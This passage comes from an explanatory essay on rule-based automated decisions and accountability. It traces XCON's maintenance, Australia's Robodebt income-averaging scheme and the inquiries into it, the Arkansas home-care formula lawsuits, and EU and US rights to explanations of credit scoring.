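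McDermott had foreseen part of this. His first rewrite, in 1980, took about four person-months and cut the program from 750 rules to 500 while adding some abilities. He and his colleagues eliminated about 150 rules by removing redundancy, finding more general rules and simplifying the program's strategies. He argued that developers could not avoid the clutter, because experts realised what they had left out only when they saw the program make a mistake. Developers therefore added knowledge piecemeal, which left the rules "convoluted". He expected XCON to need more than one rewrite. On this view, periodic rewriting is a normal part of keeping knowledge in explicit form.

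Yen and colleagues proposed a more formal remedy. Their system uses the meaning of the terms to work out whether one procedure is a special case of another, and programmers can inspect the result before running anything. They had tried it only on the monkey puzzle, with two rules and fourteen procedures.

### The people behind the rules

McDermott estimated that making XCON good enough for regular use took less than one person-year. Digital then planned a group of twelve to look after it. One person would manage the group, five would maintain and develop the rules, three would collect component data, and three would improve the flow of information between factories, engineers and sales staff. Polit writes that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system, and that a system soon becomes obsolete if nobody updates it.

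Polit also describes a more difficult handover than McDermott does. Most of the new maintainers were engineers without expertise in AI, and they needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. The two accounts are compatible, since learning a rule language takes less time than learning to maintain a program written in it. XCON's maintainers had no time to take on XSEL, a second expert system that Digital adopted to help sales staff choose components. The company set up a training programme with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

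By 1989 Digital had a set of configuration systems to support. *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) reviews a decade of lessons from designing and building them. Dennis O'Connor had been the program's main sponsor inside the company since 1979.

Digital also needed a procedure for finding mistakes. When the factory first used XCON, a technical editor checked its diagrams before technicians used them. From 1980, staff reported suspected errors on a standard form, an engineer diagnosed the cause, and the responsible part of the group fixed it. McDermott valued this as a way of testing the program continuously. The procedure made the maintainers answerable to the company, and its aim was to correct the program. XCON is therefore weak evidence on whether readable rules help an outside forum hold anyone responsible.

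Digital controlled XCON better than the word "nightmare" suggests. After seven years of heavy change, XCON still performed well, and people other than its original author were changing it. This required specialist staff, training and a rewrite. It is unclear whether a conventional program would have been cheaper to maintain, because Digital never got one to work.

### AI-generated code in 2026

Software teams now face a related problem with code written by AI. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews in March and April 2026 with eighteen senior practitioners in fields such as telecommunications, banking and defence. At one supplier of airline crew-planning software, AI had generated 22 per cent of the production code. The study proposes eight dimensions for describing how an organisation establishes trust in such work, including "Traceability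 & Comprehensibility".

Programmers can read generated code, and a team can record where each piece came from, just as Digital could trace a configuration to particular rules. But neither the code nor the record is enough to predict how the pieces will behave together. A practitioner in government IT told interviewers that worries about maintainability are older than AI and that the speed of generation intensifies them. XCON's history supports this, since its maintainers struggled with about 60 rule changes a week, all made by people. Those people could explain their intentions while they remained at the company, whereas a generated component may have no human author to ask.

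The interviews record the judgements of experienced people and do not measure how well anyone understands a particular system. One interviewee, a telecommunications architect, recommended using one AI system to write the code and another to write the safeguards around it, for the same reason that developers should not be the only people to test their own work. Tests from the same source as the code tend to check what the code does rather than what it should do.

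A consultant on underwater vehicles described what can happen when a team extends a system without retesting all of it. Engineers had given a $5 million vehicle more autonomy and skipped the usual cycle of controlled tests. In a controlled environment, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its kill switch stopped it. The consultant blamed the decision to skip the tests, not the added autonomy.

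## Benefit decisions by formula: Robodebt in Australia and home care in Arkansas

People wrote the rules for both Australia's Robodebt scheme and the formula that Arkansas adopted for allocating home care. Neither system learned from data, so the opacity of neural networks cannot explain what went wrong. Robodebt's decision rule would fit on one page. The Arkansas formula was longer, but it also consisted of conditions that a person could read.

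XCON's maintainers answered only to their employer. The governments of Australia and Arkansas applied their rules to people who depended on the results and could appeal against them, and courts, tribunals and official inquiries examined what happened. These cases therefore offer evidence, missing from XCON's history, about whether readable rules help such bodies hold anyone responsible.

### How averaging created debts

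Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits, began in 2015 to recover suspected overpayments. Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office, however, had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. The department bridged the gap by assuming that people earned the same amount every fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, described the procedure in its report. In outline, it had four steps:

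1. Compare the income a person declared to Human Services with the income employers reported to the tax office.
2. If the figures differ, send the person a letter asking for an explanation online.
3. If the person does not reply, confirms the employer's figure or cannot explain the difference, divide that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer gave.
4. For each fortnight on benefit, work out the payment due on the averaged income and claim back anything paid above it.

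Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year, correctly declaring that she earned nothing in them. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Using her actual income | Using averaged income |
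|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The alleged debt comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing. Human Services could add a 10 per cent penalty, another A$585. Each extra A$1,000 she had earned before losing her job would have increased the debt by A$250.

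Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never varies. For the warehouse worker, the result depends on how her employer filled in a form. If the employer had told the tax office that she worked only from July to December, the system would have divided the A$26,000 among those 13 fortnights and calculated no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. She could also have triggered the debt by logging on and confirming a correct total for the year. Some people did this, and the system then averaged the total without having warned them.

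Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but it had treated a discrepancy only as a reason to look at a file. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment, and asked the recipient or the employer for actual figures. Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 discrepancies with as little staff involvement as possible. The average now counted as proof unless the recipient could disprove it, perhaps with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months.

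In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department, so it could expect to use averaging for most of the others. By 27 January 2017 it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. Its notices did not explain how it had calculated the debts. If they had mentioned dividing by 26, the warehouse worker could have seen the mistake immediately.

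### Five years of warnings

People outside the department worked out the method anyway. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about averaging in 2017 and recalled in ANU Reporter that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that". Lawyers inside the government had identified the legal problem before the scheme began. The Royal Commission traced what happened to each warning:

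| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service told the minister that averaging was producing inaccurate debts | Ministers maintained that the system had not changed |
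| By mid-2018 | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had set aside debts because an average did not prove them | Human Services reworked the individual cases, did not appeal and continued averaging |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging had no legal basis in *Masterton*, a case in the Federal Court | Human Services recalculated the debt as zero and sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |
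| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that an average could not prove a debt without evidence of steady income | The government settled a second case, *Amato*, and announced on 19 November that it would no longer raise debts from averages alone |

The tribunal's rulings are good evidence for the value of a readable rule. To rule on a debt, a tribunal member needed to know only the method and the law. Under the law, a person's benefit depends on what they earned in a particular fortnight, and an average over a year cannot establish that. If a neural network had produced the debts, someone would first have had to work out how it used the tax figures. But the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, which made it easier for Human Services to correct one person's debt and keep using the same method on others.

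The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also examined the scheme's business rules and reported in April 2017 that they accurately reflected "the legislative and policy requirements". To judge this, he had to compare the rules with the law, and Social Services had legal advice from 2014 that did so. At first the department sent him only new advice, written after his investigation began, which supported averaging "as a last resort" and cited no legislation or case law. When he asked for earlier advice, officials sent the 2014 document and told him that Human Services had since changed its proposal to meet the lawyers' concerns.

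That explanation was untrue. The Royal Commission added that it made no sense, so the concealment only partly excuses the Ombudsman. He had the rules and both pieces of advice, but still decided not to question in his report whether averaging was lawful. Ministers then cited the report as proof that averaging was lawful.

The system was easy to change once the government wanted to. Unlike XCON, it had no complicated set of interacting rules to sort out, and the government ended its reliance on averages alone with a single announcement. Repairing the damage was expensive. The government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion.

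### Finding out who knew

After the 2019 concession, it was clear how averaging worked, but not who had known about the legal problem or who had kept it from Cabinet and the Ombudsman. To find out, the Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. Direct evidence was still so scarce that its report quotes emails and briefs at length to explain its conclusions.

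The most important change to the plan took place over about two weeks. Ministers were advised in a February 2015 briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that required no legislation and would supposedly leave the assessment of income unchanged. Yet it still provided for 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission considered it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed that averaging had been dropped. These explicit figures helped to establish what people knew, but they came from the budget papers, not the software.

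In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the federal bureaucracy, found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. Its authority over former officials was less clear. The Royal Commission had recommended amending the law to confirm that former agency heads could face an inquiry and to allow disciplinary declarations against former employees.

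In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body that investigates serious corruption. In April 2024 a deputy commissioner decided to take no action. After complaints, the anti-corruption commission's inspector found that its head had mismanaged a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and found that investigating all six was in the public interest. Investigators then heard from the six and 33 other witnesses in private over 35 days.

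Their report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), appeared on 11 March 2026 and contained findings of serious corrupt conduct against two people:

- **Mark Withnell**, a general manager at Human Services, misled two Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them that the online system would not involve averaging. He knew that averaging would be central to it. The investigators were not satisfied that he meant to mislead Cabinet, because colleagues might by then have persuaded him that the plan needed no legislation.
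- **Serena Wilson**, a senior official at Social Services, misled the Ombudsman in 2017. She left the 2014 legal advice out of one response and, in the next, gave a false account of how the proposal had changed.

Withnell therefore hid the method itself from another department at the planning stage by describing it falsely. By the time Wilson dealt with the Ombudsman, critics were attacking averaging in public. The legal advice was still hidden, as was the fact that officials had known of it for more than two years, and publishing the formula in 2017 would have revealed neither.

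The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. It makes its findings on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Withnell told investigators that he had always known the proposal involved averaging, and Wilson said she had probably left out the 2014 advice. This was the best evidence of what the two officials knew, but the law governing the commission's inquiries bars prosecutors from using it against them. That protection can make witnesses more forthcoming. The commission concluded that without this evidence, the case against each official would leave reasonable doubt.

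The investigators found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services in 2015. The Royal Commission had asked whether Morrison knew that the Cabinet proposal was misleading. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the outcome as a rejection of key findings against him. The two official inquiries, which studied much of the same evidence, disagreed about what individuals knew and intended, but not about how averaging worked.

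The Royal Commission recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. That would help claimants and their advisers, but the Ombudsman had already examined Robodebt's rules without stopping it. Other recommendations address the concealment more directly. Departments would have to attach any advice on the need for legislation to their Cabinet proposals, the tribunal's successor would publish important first-instance rulings on social security, and public servants would have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, a count that excludes an unnumbered proposal to end the automatic confidentiality of Cabinet documents.

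### Arkansas replaces nurses' judgement with a formula

In Arkansas, the arithmetic itself was in doubt. The state's ARChoices programme pays for help at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing, for people disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home. It is part of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of care to allow. In January 2016 the state merged two older programmes into ARChoices and began setting the hours with a method called Resource Utilization Groups. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, federal regulators had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

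*ARChoices*, a guide for recipients by the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who sued the state, explains how the method worked. A nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but software used the answers and the person's diagnoses to assign the person to one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours a week. The written algorithm took up 16 pages.

The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that most recipients could now get fewer than 40 hours of care a week, though people who met special criteria, such as needing a machine to breathe, could get more. According to Legal Aid, the maximum had been 48 hours in one programme and 56 in the other.

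Nobody has published reliable figures on the overall effect. The plaintiffs alleged that their hours had fallen by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's summary of an appeal in their case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Legal Aid says a May 2016 department review found that 47 per cent of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. State officials replied that many others had gained hours.

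They also argued that the nurses' discretion had invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Recipients answered that the state had no evidence of such bias. Both arguments appear in the Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an extract from a news report. The state's concern is reasonable in principle, since two nurses might allow the same person different hours of care. A fixed rule prevents that as long as the software follows it.

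### What the lawsuits exposed

The first lawsuit reached trial in a federal court in October 2016. Ethel Jacobs, a recipient, argued that the state had not given her adequate notice of why it was cutting her care, and that the programme lacked "ascertainable standards", meaning standards that a person could find out. She won the claim about notice but lost the one about standards, according to *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016). The state could therefore have standards that satisfied the court and still fail to explain a decision to the person it affected.

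Testing the decision in court took money and expertise. In July 2017, after Jacobs had died, the judge ordered the state to pay US$83,787 for depositions and 379 hours of legal work, according to the docket on Justia.

Much of what is known about the software's faults comes from the plaintiffs' side. Legal Aid says that the head of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could. In the federal trial, the state's software and the method's founder produced different results for the same client. According to the news organisation The Markup (2020), the litigation also revealed that the company that implemented the tool had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, a mistake that lowered the care hours of hundreds of people.

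The claim for explicit representations first requires the running program to match the written method, and these errors meant that it did not. MYCIN avoided this problem by printing the same rules it ran. In Arkansas, one party designed the method and another turned it into software, so someone had to check that the software matched the method. The same problem occurred on a larger scale in Colorado in the mid-2000s, when programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's public benefits system and some pregnant women wrongly lost Medicaid as a result.

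The written method was still valuable once somebody used it, because it gave an independent answer to compare with the software's. The plaintiffs could then show that the program was wrong by the state's own standard. A model that had learned to assign hours from past cases would have provided no such standard, because its output would have been the only statement of the rule.

Even if it had worked perfectly, the software would not have shown why a group received its number of hours. Legal Aid says that the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set those numbers. Clancey could not tell from MYCIN's tetracycline rule why the age limit was 8, but a physician could supply the reason. If the Arkansas data are gone, a recipient who thinks her group should get more hours cannot examine the basis for the number, and an official who wants to update it has no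 basis for a new one.

Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the system, disputes that people need to understand it. "My washing machine isn't simple," he told a reporter, adding that at some point people have to trust the experts. But the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean, while a disabled person who loses ten hours of care has no way to tell whether a correct assessment would have produced the same result. Fries's argument would be stronger if the department had employed someone able to check the calculation. He also called the way Arkansas introduced the system "really stupid", having advised the state to phase in the changes and give staff some room to adjust the results.

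Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho takes the opposite view: "You have to be able to understand what a machine did." Idaho's own formula for care budgets cut some of them by as much as 42 per cent, and the state refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. A lawsuit revealed that the state had discarded most of its flawed data and built the formula from what was left. If people had understood the formula, they might still not have accepted the cuts, but they would have discovered the weakness of the data sooner.

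### A ban over missing notice, and a simpler system

Seven recipients sued in state court in January 2017. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the formula for anyone in the state. He based the order on inadequate public notice, not on the coding errors, because the department's announcement of the 2015 rule had not described the nature and significance of the change. The department's *Financial Impact Statement*, filed with the rule, gave its purposes as raising the rate for personal care from US$16.76 to US$18 an hour and merging two programmes. Neither purpose indicated that nurses would lose their say over hours.

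The department obtained an emergency rule within days. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. According to Justia's summary, the Arkansas Supreme Court later reversed the contempt finding because the emergency rule had not violated the express terms of his earlier order. One justice dissented, writing that the department appeared to have "circumvented" the order.

Meanwhile, the state said it could neither enrol new people nor regularly assess the 8,800 already receiving care. Legal Aid argued that the state could simply let nurses decide the hours again, but the state had better evidence on this point. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a federal Medicaid official had told the state in an email that it "may not use nurse discretion" to allocate hours. Arkansas had written the formula into its agreement with the federal government, so it could no longer drop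 the formula on its own.

The department then completed the required public process, and a new rule reinstating the formula took effect on 1 October 2018. Griffen lifted his ban, and in April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the state's appeal as moot (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). A lawmaker on the panel that let the new rule through told protesting recipients that the formula was "not the system we want". The litigation had forced the state to announce its method properly and had exposed serious errors, but no court had decided whether the number of hours was fair.

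In 2019 Arkansas replaced the formula with a method that is easier to follow. Assessors estimate how many minutes of help a person needs with each task and add them up. If someone needs 20 minutes a day for bathing and 15 for dressing, those two tasks come to 245 minutes a week, or about four hours. A recipient who disagrees with the total can say which estimate is wrong.

The new system did not end the disputes. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, calls the system less complex but says that it found 30 per cent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many of them lost their care before they could appeal. Federal and state rules require the department to continue benefits until a hearing if the person appeals in time. Legal Aid of Arkansas says it told the department at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019 that the department was routinely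 failing to do this.

Ginger Elder had been receiving about 30 hours of home care a week when the Arkansas Department of Human Services sent her a notice in March 2019 ending her benefits. The department withdrew the notice and restored her care in June 2020, according to the allegations summarised in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Elder v. Putnam* (2021). She and other recipients sued officials by name. State lawyers denied any deliberate wrongdoing and argued that the officials were immune, but the judge allowed the case to proceed, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Department leaders could then be questioned under oath. In August 2023 the department agreed to pay US$460,000 and to change its procedures to avoid improperly cutting people's care, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*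 (2023).

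## Credit scores and the legal right to an explanation

Most people affected by Robodebt or the Arkansas care cuts depended on lawyers, tribunals and inquiries to find out how the formulas worked. In the European Union, a person can demand an explanation directly from the organisation that made an automated decision about them. A woman known in court papers as CK tested that right after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness. In her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) set out what such an explanation must contain.

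The right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 bars decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

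CK sought her explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, although the phone company had turned her away. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that calculating a score can be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily. Otherwise a bureau could deny having made a decision, and the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a company that could say it did not know how the score worked.

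### What CK had obtained

CK first complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company challenged the order, arguing that its method was a trade secret. On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. By then the company had told CK a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The court found that she could not understand from this how the score had come about. It gave the company two weeks to explain properly or to justify its refusal.

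The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and in January 2020 the city declined because it concluded that the company had already told her enough. Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the administrative court that heard her appeal, found that the city was not entitled to reach that conclusion, since its job was to carry out the ruling.

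The Vienna court thought that the little information CK had received was also very likely false. According to the company, its automated rating gave her an especially high standing, yet the operator had refused her on the basis of that rating. If the information was false, CK was in the same position as the loan applicant whose letter quotes a rule that the lender never applied.

The Vienna court now had to enforce the 2019 ruling itself. It could impose a daily fine until the company complied, but only if it first specified what compliance would consist of. It appointed a university professor as its expert. In February 2022 he reported that the company should disclose:

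- the data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the formula, in a form that produced her score when someone put her values into it;
- the number that the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same number, so that she could see, for example, at what age her value would change.

He also proposed a way to check whether the company was telling the truth. The company would list at least 100 other people's scores, calculated with the same method in the six months before and after CK's, and document each in the same way. The court could accept a smaller sample of at least 25. The company would have to explain any score that the disclosed formula did not reproduce. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the computer systems.

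This is a practical test of faithfulness. A company could invent a formula that fits one customer, but it would struggle to invent one that also fits 100 others. But the check exposes other people's data, so the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much CK was entitled to see.

### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining.

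Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The CJEU reasoned that the purpose of the explanation is to let CK contest the decision. A formula would not help most people do that. The legal blog Data Protection Report notes some support for this in research from the UK's financial regulator, where people who received more detail about how an algorithm works showed worse judgement on average.

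The ruling suggests a more useful explanation, in which the company tells CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A national court could find this sufficient. This is a counterfactual explanation, like those in the last column of the loan table. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, connects the idea to a 2018 article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who proposed explaining automated decisions in this way "without opening the black box". As with the loan network, a company can find a counterfactual by rerunning the system with changed inputs. Data Protection Report cautions that if a model's own developers do not fully understand it, such explanations may take much time and money to produce and may still be approximate.

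The expert's list and the CJEU's standard serve different needs. CK could understand a statement that the company would have accepted her at a different address, but she could not check it. If she had the formula, she could check it against her own score, perhaps with help, but might not learn what to dispute. The CJEU addressed the apparent contradiction in her case by requiring the company to also explain how the real result came about if the rating behind the refusal differed from the one it described to her.

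Under the ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the affected person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. In Bovens's terms, the authority or court is a forum with a right to information that the affected person may never receive. Under the same rule, the Idaho officials who called their care formula a trade secret would have had to show it to a judge.

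*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary by consumer lawyers, calls this a first step, since consumers still have no right to get the protected information directly. Data Protection Report raises the question of whether authorities and courts have the technical expertise to assess a company's secrets. The court in Vienna had already hired a professor to provide that expertise, even though the contract at issue was worth only €120 a year.

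### After the ruling

The CJEU interprets EU law but does not decide the underlying dispute (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). CK's case therefore went back to the court in Vienna, more than five years after she had won a final ruling that the company owed her an explanation.

Other people benefited sooner. Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit bureaus to warn that a general description of scoring methods would probably not be enough and that an answer must concern the individual's own case. Bureaus that do not answer properly or cooperate with the authority risk fines.

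Credit bureaus can also lose in court on grounds that don't require explaining a score. *CRIF illegally collected data of millions in Austria* (2026), published by noyb, a privacy organisation that brings such cases, reports that Austria's Supreme Court ruled against the credit bureau CRIF for collecting data from address publishers, which had gathered it for a different purpose. To establish this, a court needs to know where the data came from, but it doesn't need the weights in the scoring formula.

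### Three true answers to the same question

Suppose a credit bureau publishes its entire scoring formula, which adds up points for payment history, credit use (the share of available credit a person has drawn) and length of credit history. An applicant who needs 70 points has 55, and she asks for the main reason she fell short.

| | Payment history | Credit use | Length of history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
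| Applicant's points | 30 | 20 | 5 | 55 |
| Maximum | 60 | 50 | 40 | 150 |
| *Gap from the maximum* | *30* | *30* | ***35*** | |
| Average of all applicants | 50 | 25 | 15 | 90 |
| *Gap from that average* | ***20*** | *5* | *10* | |
| Average of applicants who only just passed | 36 | 20 | 15 | 71 |
| *Gap from that average* | *6* | *0* | ***10*** | |

Her short credit history is the main reason if the baseline is the maximum or the people who only just passed. If the baseline is the average of all applicants, the main reason is her payment history. The arithmetic is correct in each case, and the formula does not determine which baseline to use.

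The comparison with the average also depends on who else applies. If other applicants' payment records worsen and their average falls from 50 to 38, her gap on payment history shrinks to 8. The length of her credit history then becomes the main reason, although neither her record nor the formula has changed.

The choice affects what she does next. Suppose her payment history wrongly lists a payment as missed. A letter that gives payment history as the main reason would prompt her to check the record and find the mistake. If the letter mentions only her short credit history, she may conclude that she can only wait. Both letters would accurately reflect the formula, but only the first would help her contest the decision.

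A counterfactual explanation doesn't require choosing a comparison, because it starts from the pass mark. She is 15 points short, and any one of the three factors could supply them: payment history at 45, credit use at 35 or length of history at 20. But that gives three answers, plus combinations, and somebody has to decide which to tell her. She might be able to improve her credit use within weeks by paying off a card, while lengthening her credit history could take years. The bureau can list every option when there are three factors, but it has to select when there are fifty.

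### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to a statement of the specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, these must be the principal reasons, and a lender cannot simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. This duty applies whether a computer or a loan officer made the decision.

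The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender to select reasons from a scoring system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. For the invented applicant in the points example, the first method ranks payment history first and the second ranks length of history first, so two lenders with identical formulas could lawfully give her different main reasons.

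In practice a notice usually lists several reasons, so both factors would probably appear. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. It also forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason, even one, such as the age of a car, whose link to creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against her, so she learns which factor the lender used but not its justification, as with MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

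The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, stated in 2022 that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use an algorithm too complex to explain. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on a range of subjects, and in November 2025 it proposed narrowing other parts of Regulation B, mainly those on discrimination. Neither step could abolish the duty to give specific reasons, because Congress wrote it into the Act.

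The American duty is easier to satisfy than the European one, which is part of its strength. Under the European one, CK spent years arguing about what "meaningful information" meant. An American lender has to send a short list of reasons and can use a sample form, as long as the reasons listed are the real ones. But the applicant cannot tell from the list whether the lender gave the real reasons.

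### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. If an organisation uses a high-risk AI system in a decision about a person, she can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

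| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The organisation behind the automated decision, which can be a credit bureau | The lender | The organisation that uses the AI system |
| If a person makes the final decision | The right generally does not apply | The duty still applies | The right can still apply |
| What the applicant receives | The procedure and principles applied to her data | The principal reasons for the refusal | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

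The Act also covers AI other than neural networks. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists AI technologies, starting with symbolic AI and expert systems.

The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given on the *Article 86* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act. The amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems but did not mention Article 86 among them. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates.

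However, the amendment also postponed Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk. For credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III, the article takes effect on 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have postponed the right explicitly if they had wanted to. The wording of Article 86 favours the applicant, but the lender can point out that the Act classifies systems as high-risk only through Article 6.

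The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the classification rule takes effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that keeps its present scoring model could remain outside Article 86 after December 2027. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

According to the compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* (agentliability-eu.pages.dev), the organisation that uses the system must give the applicant an explanation, based on instructions that the system's provider has to supply under Article 13. But Article 13 is among the postponed requirements. If Article 86 already applies, a lender may have to give explanations for 16 months before the provider has to supply those instructions.

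### When no single firm can explain

Ana Jankov, a partner at a consultancy, and Dominic Piernot, co-founder of a technology company, argue that the organisation legally bound to explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs. An association of privacy professionals published their argument, *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, on 25 November 2026. A decision may pass through a company, its software supplier, a cloud service and the developer of the underlying model, and each may hold part of the record. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the documents it retrieved, the thresholds in force or any later processing of its output. Suppliers also update their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

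The applicant with 55 points shows why this matters even without a neural network. Suppose the bureau calculates her score and a phone operator sets the pass mark at 70. The bureau can explain her score but may not know that the operator refused her, and the operator has never seen the formula. Somebody needs both the formula and the pass mark to tell her that 15 more points for credit use would have got her the contract. If the operator's software supplier then changes the pass mark to 60 and keeps no record of the old one, nobody can reconstruct her refusal, even though the calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

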